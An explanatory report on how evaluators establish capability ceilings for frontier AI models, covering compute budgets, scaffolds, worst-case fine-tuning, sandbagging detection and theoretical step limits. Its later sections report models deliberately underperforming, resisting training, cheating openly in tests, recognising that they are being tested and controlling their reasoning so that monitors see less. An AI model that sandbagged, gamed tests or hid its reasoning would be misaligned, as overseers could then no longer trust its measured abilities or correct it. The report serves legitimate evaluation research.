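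AISI later calculated time horizons at an 80% success rate in *More compute, more capability*. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure involves some extrapolation, because AISI lists the longest task in the set at 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, so these tasks can't show what a larger budget would add.

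Token limits affect long tasks most. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. It found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the tasks that matter for a ceiling on long plans. In AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have reported a ceiling set by their own token limit.

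Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, so the error from testing with a small budget grows over time. Among models from the past year, progress in time horizons appears about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Long runs may help unusually much in hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four other fields, with ten attempts per task and up to 999 answers allowed per attempt. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget in common use.

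| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

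The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

The small gains have different causes. The usual budgets for the two software tests were already large, and AISI puts the improvement on such tests at about 25% from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. On HealthBench, the score barely changed when the budget rose more than 600-fold. A model has little to check its medical advice against, whereas it can test code by running it. Even so, letting models revise their answers raised the HealthBench score by 14 points when each attempt's best answer was counted, so a flat curve for one method doesn't show that every method fails.

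Feedback made a large difference on some tests. In half the runs, software told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, retrying added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Evaluators should match the feedback to the threat. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, so a test that reports success is realistic. Someone attempting a difficult biology experiment may wait weeks for an ambiguous result, so a score that depends on immediate feedback would overstate the help they could get.

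McFadyen and colleagues also drew on AISI's hacking data. All ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag challenges were still improving when they reached the 50-million limit, so the results don't establish a ceiling for any of them.

Irregular suggests that evaluators choose a budget by looking at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small token budgets because few short attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again because the extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for measuring what a model can do cheaply. It is too low for establishing a ceiling, because an attacker who needs only one success might well pay more. AISI is working on a stricter rule, which is to raise the budget until the model stops solving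 new tasks.

### One kernel task, two scaffolds

In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, a model has to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code used in running AI systems. Anthropic estimates that a 4-fold speedup would take an expert about one hour, a 200-fold speedup about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup in its best run with the company's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. The first result was just below the mark for 8 hours of expert work, and the second was well above the mark for 40 hours. The estimate in hours makes the jump look bigger than it was, since the speedup only slightly more than doubled. But a developer using either mark as a threshold would have concluded that the model was below it with the standard scaffold and above it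 with the experimental one.

Anthropic took the kernel result as a sign of "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling rather than fundamental model limitations". It did not base its ceiling for Opus 4.6 on this test, since most of its tests of this kind were saturated. But it called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and gave the kernel result as a reason.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the new model had reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold. The old model had therefore already done slightly better with an improved scaffold than its much stronger successor did with the standard one. A developer who expected the 190-fold ceiling to hold until the next model came out would have been wrong.

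These are the best scores from many runs, and such scores vary erratically. With the standard scaffold, the older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 252-fold, higher than Opus 4.6. Luck may therefore explain part of the difference between 190 and 427, but probably not all of it.

The April card also discloses that Anthropic's testing software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of context, the text a model can take in at once, even when they could handle a million. When Anthropic re-ran the tests for Opus 4.6, whose results it had published in February, the kernel score was still 190-fold. Anthropic says the corrections don't change its earlier conclusions. The mistake turned out to be minor, but nobody could have known that from the original scores. Software errors, as well as a lack of ideas, can make elicitation fall short.

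### When a different scaffold adds little

METR measures time horizons with its own fairly simple scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial coding agents would do better, comparing them with METR's scaffolds by repeatedly resampling the test results. Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, while OpenAI's Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

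Other comparisons of coding agents had similar results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that switching scaffolds changed a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points. Vaughan (2026), in *Don't Blame the LLM*, describes a study that ran one model with 35 successive releases of the same coding scaffold. The success rate varied between 23% and 39% with no significant upward trend, so months of development had not clearly improved it. The test had only 50 tasks, so some of the variation was probably chance.

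This evidence is consistent with the InterCode result, because METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good, while the original InterCode agent had very little access to its own history. Once a scaffold gives the model its full history, suitable tools and enough time, swapping it for another ordinary scaffold seems to add little. That should reassure developers who already provide these basics. METR's comparison is weaker evidence about specialised scaffolds like the one in the kernel test, which may suit a particular task far better than a general-purpose coding agent.

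A scaffold's efficiency can also matter more than its success rate suggests. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of up to 40 times in the tokens used per solved task. The extra tokens only add cost when the budget is generous, but under a tight limit an inefficient scaffold may run out before it finishes, making the model look less able than it is.

### Whose efforts must the testers match?

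How hard testers must try depends on the threat, as Barnett and Thiergart argued. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. In human-bounding elicitation, testers stand in for a person who might misuse the model. In generalization-bounding elicitation, they try to anticipate the model itself, which might do better in real use than in the test because something in its new surroundings brings out an ability.

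For human misuse, a developer can defend a measured ceiling by comparing its testers' labour and skill with those of likely attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to use the model and whose members are probably more skilled. The team can't outdo the whole open-source community, which may invent better scaffolds after the test. But terrorists would mostly learn of those methods when they are published, and the team could then repeat its tests with them. This argument depends on the model staying on the developer's servers, where the developer can still restrict it if the new results are worse.

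The comparison should also include computing budgets. Evaluators spread their money over many tasks, while an attacker can spend everything on one target. McFadyen and colleagues' hacking data include five attempts per task. At AISI's average of $10 a run, an attacker could make 100 attempts for $1,000. An evaluation team with better hackers could still miss a rare success that an attacker would find by making more attempts.

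Counting staff doesn't help when testers have to anticipate the model itself. A model may underperform deliberately, but Redwood Research is also concerned about more mundane failures. Models are trained largely on human writing and may imitate human methods in a test even when another approach would suit them better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. Fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations could therefore teach it a worse method than it would have used otherwise. Testers also can't demonstrate skills they lack. For example, a model might recognise the author of an anonymous account from the writing style, and no tester would think to look for that.

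Redwood Research suggests testing elicitation methods on models whose true ability is known because researchers deliberately trained them to underperform. If fine-tuning recovers the hidden performance in varied cases, that is evidence it would work on other models. This approach can't reveal abilities that nobody has yet brought out of any model, because researchers would have nothing to compare the result with.

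### Worst-case fine-tuning of open-weight models

Repeating the tests helps little once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't take them back. Anyone can remove the refusals, add tools or train the model further. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that tests of an open-weight model should therefore include the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the larger version as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking.

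*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its own best methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The first stage rewarded compliance with harmful requests and brought refusals close to zero. OpenAI then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

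The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On written questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline. The fine-tuned model still scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had created training data for that task. OpenAI reported trying a majority vote over many answers on only one biology test, a multiple-choice set on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and it did not raise the score.

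Fine-tuning for hacking made no clear difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed because of general weaknesses such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. On OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other methods, including choosing the best of several proposed actions, added no more than four percentage points.

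Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model could solve 75% of professional-level challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. They think that many attempts would be feasible for someone looking for flaws in a private copy of some software, but would probably deter an attacker who wants to go unnoticed on a live system. The ceiling on hacking is therefore much harder to raise by repetition when failed attempts are visible.

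OpenAI justified the ceiling mainly by comparing the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, which it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. For biology, High means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by a single point. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

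This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because OpenAI tested what the model could do after a serious attempt to misuse it. But the result is a worst case only among the methods OpenAI tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and their training data limited. They also did not put back the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although they found little sign that the filtering had weakened the model. A real attacker would probably lack OpenAI's training methods but would have years to benefit from other people's improvements.

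The comparison also depends on the judgement about o3 being sound. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the judgement depended heavily on the fourth, which tested finding errors in protocols. METR asked OpenAI to check that test more carefully and to train the model on similar material, and OpenAI did both. It found that an earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance.

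METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. The review was narrow because OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

METR considered six recommendations urgent and counts five of them as implemented. The exception was a request for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them with METR or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore judge how hard OpenAI tried to raise the model's scores, but not how much higher the scores would need to be to cross the threshold.

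## What if the model does worse in the test than it could?

A model's training can lead it to give less than its best answer, and the measured ceiling will then be too low even if the test provides good tools and a large computing budget. Evaluators can try to detect this underperformance, or try to train it away without knowing whether it is there.

### Refusal, imitation and sandbagging

When a model does worse in a test than it could, the cause is usually that it refuses the task. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, so the evidence for a capability ceiling came from the helpful-only version, which fell well short of running a campaign on its own.

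Redwood Research points out that even a helpful-only model may perform below its ability, because it may have an unintended aversion to dangerous tasks. Anthropic therefore checks for refusals. In one such check, described by the company and quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, an AI grader searched a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version, for refusals and sandbagging. Refusals are fairly manageable, since they are usually visible and a model with this aversion will tend to refuse many dangerous tasks. Developers can include some of those tasks in the helpful-only training, which should remove the aversion.

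Outside testers often have to work with the public version of a model. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, most of these testers got a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes their choice between scoring the task as a failure and letting an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Neither option measures what Fable 5 could do on that task.

Models can also learn from their training text to imitate human limits, which is harder to notice. A 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated may be an example. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites this finding as a case of a model having an ability without showing it.

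Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. A model might do it to avoid restrictions or retraining, or a dishonest developer might build it in, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from regulators. Developers could also cause it by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that training meant to delete dangerous knowledge might only hide it, and that training a model not to refuse openly might leave it complying without really trying.

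In staged experiments, researchers have seen models sandbag without being told to. In late 2025 METR knew of no case in ordinary use where an agent had tried to hide its general programming ability. Such cases would be easy to miss, though. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging means scoring below one's true ability, which the evaluator may not know.

### The argument for fine-tuning

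Redwood Research sets out an argument that fine-tuning a model on a dangerous task removes underperformance. The argument has three premises: a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, the training signal penalises it for this, and training then removes the behaviour. If all three hold, a low score after fine-tuning reflects a real limit, and the evaluator doesn't need to find out why the model underperformed.

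Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on models in which they had deliberately hidden an ability. They trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover. Most of the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions.

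**The behaviour must appear in training.** Evaluators may have very few dangerous tasks to train on. Suppose they have ten and randomly assign five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half, so the underperformance never appears in training. Evaluators also have a reason to keep the two halves different, because training on a test task might teach the model a skill it didn't have.

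Unlocking generalized better than one might expect. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others. When a model's programming and mathematics were both locked, training on one usually unlocked the other, and this mostly worked even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject where the model had not been underperforming did little to unlock the rest, as the premise would predict.

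**The training signal must penalise underperformance.** Demonstrations used for training need to be about as good as the model's best work. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their true ability, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

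Evaluators can instead reward good answers, but only if graders can recognise them. If a grader can't tell the model's best answer from a mediocre one, both earn the same reward and the model loses nothing by holding back. Training might also teach it to exploit the graders' mistakes. Redwood Research thinks extra effort can postpone this problem, since a person could spend a week judging what an agent did in five minutes. Extra effort would not help if the model's best work were beyond any expert's understanding. Tasks that can be checked automatically, such as writing a program that runs correctly, avoid much of this problem, but research plans can't be checked that way.

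Training must then remove the behaviour, and with good demonstrations it usually did. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Redwood Research suggests, plausibly, that "don't hold back" is a simple rule, so a model shouldn't need many examples to learn it.

Even with good demonstrations, training can fail to correct underperformance. If a model underperforms only rarely, this hardly affects its average result in training, so training may not correct it. That would matter a great deal where one success is enough to cause the harm. A model might also learn a job over a month of continuous work, and developers may have no way to train on anything that long.

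Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that it can only reward good answers the model produces. In one method, Greenblatt and colleagues collected 640 answers from the model, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This kind of training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward.

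Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied a harder case by training models to underperform deliberately on certain tasks in biosecurity and AI research. Some of these models then resisted reinforcement learning altogether. Supervised training, in which the model copies good examples, worked much better. The researchers selected a smaller model's best work as examples, and about 100 training steps restored a model's programming ability. Jang and colleagues caution that evaluators may not have complete examples for the dangerous tasks they care about.

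Jang and colleagues modelled the biosecurity experiment on the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The experiment gives no reason to think that gpt-oss was sandbagging, but a score that stays flat under reinforcement learning is no longer enough on its own to rule it out.

### How realistic are models with a planted secret?

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, and real underperformance might be harder to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this on very small models doing a toy task. Models whose ability was locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The total was still small, which is somewhat reassuring.

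Testing several kinds of locked model also helps. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary password-locked models and others made with a technique called circuit breaking. It compared worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

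A newer approach examines the model's internal activity. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, gave four models the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They compared the activity of the attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of the text, and then switched off the small share of heads whose connections had weakened most. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were trying to answer correctly. But the comparison needs a condition in which the model is known to be trying, and an evaluator with a suspect model may not have one.

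### A blind test of the evaluators

Researchers who lock a model themselves already know what they are looking for. Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, removed that advantage with a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could. The other three performed as well as they could but had features likely to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages halfway through an answer. A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

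The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
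| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It even wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its percentages, but its judgements were still wrong. Yew was a copy of a small public model, padded to look larger. The team expected more from a model of its apparent size and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

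Training helped only where the team had time to use it properly. The team trained models on a single correct demonstration of a task, and Cedar improved so much that the team caught it. The team ran out of time to do the same for the hacking challenges, so it trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly cleared it. The first premise failed here because Oak had nothing to unlearn on the tasks used for training. After the game, the researchers found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

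The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, which means much of that gain came from something other than removing sandbagging. Honest models improved too, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. This matters less for setting a ceiling, because the developer needs to know how well the model can do, whatever was holding it back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on demonstrations of the test task itself, and they think removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

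Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't reveal any hidden ability, although it had worked in some earlier studies that used training data closer to the test. A helpful-only version may therefore still sandbag. Detectors that read the model's internal activity responded strongly to Cedar, but they also responded to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

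The game had one blue team and only two sandbagging models in the main round, both built from the same original model, so we can't infer a general detection rate from it. The red team was also trying to fool the evaluators, which may have made its models harder to detect than models that develop the behaviour by accident. But the red team's models may have been easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

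### Arguing that a model is not sandbagging

When evaluators can't train the model on every dangerous task, they can look for other reasons to believe its scores, such as whether they fit the trend across models. If each new model improves about as much as expected from its extra training, a sudden shortfall should stand out. This works best for abilities that improve steadily, which many abilities don't do.

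The pattern of errors can also be informative. Models usually do worse on harder problems, so one that solves hard problems and fails easy ones is worth investigating. According to Redwood Research, a sandbagging model that underperforms on only a few tasks will have odd-looking results, while one that underperforms on many has to keep doing so despite all the engineers trying to improve it. But evaluators can only spot odd results if they know what normal ones look like, and for unusual abilities they often don't. Cedar's mistakes resembled those of an honest weaker model, and careful reading of its transcripts did not reveal that it was sandbagging.

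A stricter version of this check comes from clinical psychology, where examiners test whether patients are faking a disability. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score about as well as by guessing, so a score far below that suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 15 or fewer correct answers only about 1% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models that had been told to underperform, and their scores did not fall below chance. One of the models favoured certain answer positions instead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines that pattern as a possible warning sign but notes that a more sophisticated model may not show it. A score at chance therefore does little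 to rule out sandbagging, although a score far below chance is strong evidence for it.

Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI reviewer read GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about how it had trained the model and what it knew about the model's abilities. OpenAI's written answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

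METR left the checklist's details and exact wording out of the published GPT-5 report, though Sato, who works there, wrote that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. It published a fuller summary three months later with its evaluation of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities;
- it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
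- the abilities METR measured were in line with the increase in training;
- it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results;
- it had shared any methods or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

These answers cover things that no outside test could show. The point about training pressure matters most, because reasoning traces are much weaker evidence if the developer has penalised a model for what it writes in them. But METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them. The answers also cover only what OpenAI knew, so they would miss an accidental cause that nobody at the company had noticed.

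METR searched the reasoning traces in only 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using an AI monitor for 51 and reading the other 30 by hand. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier test, it had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. Only 31 of the transcripts came from a test of ability, and 11 of those were from an early version of the model. If real sandbagging is as easy to catch as the artificial examples, and the runs are independent, finding none in 31 transcripts only rules out, at 95% confidence, sandbagging in more than about 12% of runs.

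METR called its evidence weak and relied more on two other considerations. The results were in line with those from earlier models and other tests, and the model seemed too unreliable on long tasks to carry out sophisticated deception. The second consideration is itself a capability ceiling, so using it to support another ceiling is circular. METR partly avoided this by basing it on earlier models, whose abilities people had seen in wide use, but the argument gets weaker as models become more reliable.

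### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell a test from real use. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already tell the two apart with high reliability. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise METR's tasks as tests fairly easily. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models underperformed more when researchers deliberately made them more aware of being evaluated. Jang and colleagues found that leading models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back in training. The models did so more often when they discovered facts about their situation themselves than when the instructions supplied those facts.

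A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't by itself show that it is misleading anyone. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* discusses a correlation between GPT-5's awareness of testing and its honest behaviour, but Apollo Research no longer considers this clear evidence that the model was honest because it recognised a test. Models can also misread their situation. Forkast reports that in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong about what the test measured.

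Still, a model's awareness that it is being tested weakens most of the arguments against sandbagging. A smooth trend is less reassuring if every recent model on it could recognise the test. Reasoning traces are weaker evidence if a model can control what it writes in them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging by Claude Mythos 5.1, but that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Anthropic treats this ability as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The developer's assurances about training are less affected, since they don't depend on how the model behaves in the test.

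Evaluators have begun to report test awareness as a limit on their own work. Ivanov notes in a forum comment that Apollo gave it as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. In its review of Anthropic's risk report on the same model, METR (2026) recommended investigating test awareness and disguised reasoning more deeply.

By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR more access and information than it had for GPT-5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to its questionnaire. The model reasoned about the test environment and cheated openly, so often that METR (2026) could not robustly measure its ability. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. It might worry more if future models appear to misbehave much less, since they may have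 learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators can't tell from a traditional pre-release evaluation whether a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

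## Can theory or puzzles show how many steps a model can manage?

A ceiling that followed from a model's design would avoid most of the problems with tests, because it would hold however evaluators prompted the model and whether or not the model was trying. Some researchers have looked for such a limit on long tasks. Theorists have proved limits on what a language model can do when it answers immediately, but these don't give a maximum number of steps, and they are less restrictive when the model can write out its work. Experiments with puzzles suggested a limit of at most a few hundred steps, but another team exceeded it five months later.

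### What one pass through the network can do

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer sends its text through a fixed stack of layers, and each pass produces one token. Every layer works on the whole text in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations the network can carry out one after another in one pass, however long the problem is.

Suppose someone swaps five cups around on a table and asks where each one ended up. Following the swaps one at a time takes one operation per swap. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, which handles 1,000 swaps in about ten rounds. But longer lists still take more rounds, and a network with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out of layers.

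Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, and the number of components they need doesn't grow too fast as the input gets longer. Most theorists think that tracking the cups and working out whether one-way streets connect two places are both outside this class. Nobody has proved that, so even this limit depends partly on a conjecture.

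Writing out intermediate steps helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. The model can write down where the cups are after one swap, then use that to work out the next. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing different amounts of intermediate text.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
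|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and probably still not the one-way streets |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve by reading the input once, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

To prove the last result, they showed how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. Each token records what the machine changed, and the transformer looks back through these records to reconstruct the machine's memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. One of its examples, reordering five objects, is the cup problem.

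These positive results apply to a slightly idealised transformer and show only that suitable weights exist, which training might never find. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. The negative results are firmer, because a model can't learn to do something that no setting of its weights allows.

The negative results are of little use as a ceiling. They describe what happens as problems grow without limit, and they don't identify a size at which a particular model fails. A 100-layer network that used two layers for each round of combining swaps could in principle complete 50 rounds, enough for about a quadrillion swaps. Agents also normally write as they work, so the single-pass limit doesn't apply to them.

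A ceiling on unwritten reasoning could still be useful if it forced a model to write down any complicated plan, because a monitor could then read the plan. But that ceiling is rising. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong student competitors about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for models AISI had tested earlier. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's design.

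One such change might mean the theorem no longer applies. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a network reuses the same layers several times before producing a token. A fixed number of repeats would only make the network deeper, but if the number can grow with the problem, the network has no fixed depth and the proof doesn't cover it.

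### What small errors do to a long task

Another argument for a limit on long tasks is that mistakes accumulate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task a model can complete under two simplifying assumptions, which are that every step has the same chance p of success and that the model never recovers from a mistake. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, and the model has even odds of finishing when

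pⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

The table gives this length for three levels of accuracy, along with the length that the model would still complete once in 100 attempts.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Steps completed once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 458 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 46,049 |

The last column matters more for safety. Someone who measured 99% accuracy per step might report that the model "cannot plan beyond 69 steps", but the model would complete a plan more than six times as long in one attempt out of 100. A developer that needs the success rate to stay below one in 1,000 could rule out only plans of more than about 690 steps.

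The formula also means that a small gain in accuracy can raise the limit a lot. To double the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing, from 64 to 128, a model needs to improve its accuracy per step from 98.9% to 99.5%. Sinha and colleagues show that the achievable length can keep growing exponentially even as the gains per step shrink. An evaluator who tracked only short tasks would see almost no improvement, and so would have little reason to revise a ceiling that the model was about to exceed.

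Neither assumption holds exactly for real models. Sinha and colleagues find that accuracy does not stay constant over a long task. If it falls as the task goes on, the formula overestimates how many steps the model can manage. They also find that models may correct their mistakes, in which case the formula underestimates the number. A model that got 1% of its steps wrong but corrected nine out of ten of its errors in time would do as well as one with 99.9% accuracy, and its even-odds length would be 693 steps instead of 69.

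Software can also catch errors from outside. Suppose that it asks the model for each step three times and takes the majority answer. If the three tries are independent and each has a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. The even-odds length rises from 69 steps to roughly 2,300. The model is no better than before, and the developer or attacker pays three times as much to run it.

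But if the three tries share all their errors, voting doesn't help, and the even-odds length stays at 69 steps. Partial overlap also greatly reduces the benefit of voting. Suppose one step in 1,000 is of a kind the model always gets wrong, and the rest of its 1% error rate is random. Three-way voting then gives about 560 steps instead of 2,300. More votes cannot raise this above 693, because the chain still breaks at the first step the model always gets wrong.

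So anyone setting a ceiling from a per-step error rate also needs to know how many of the errors recur when the model tries again, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. A model with 99% accuracy per step might manage 69 steps or many thousands, depending on how many of its errors recur and on the software around it.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. This makes the puzzle convenient for testing how many steps a model can manage.

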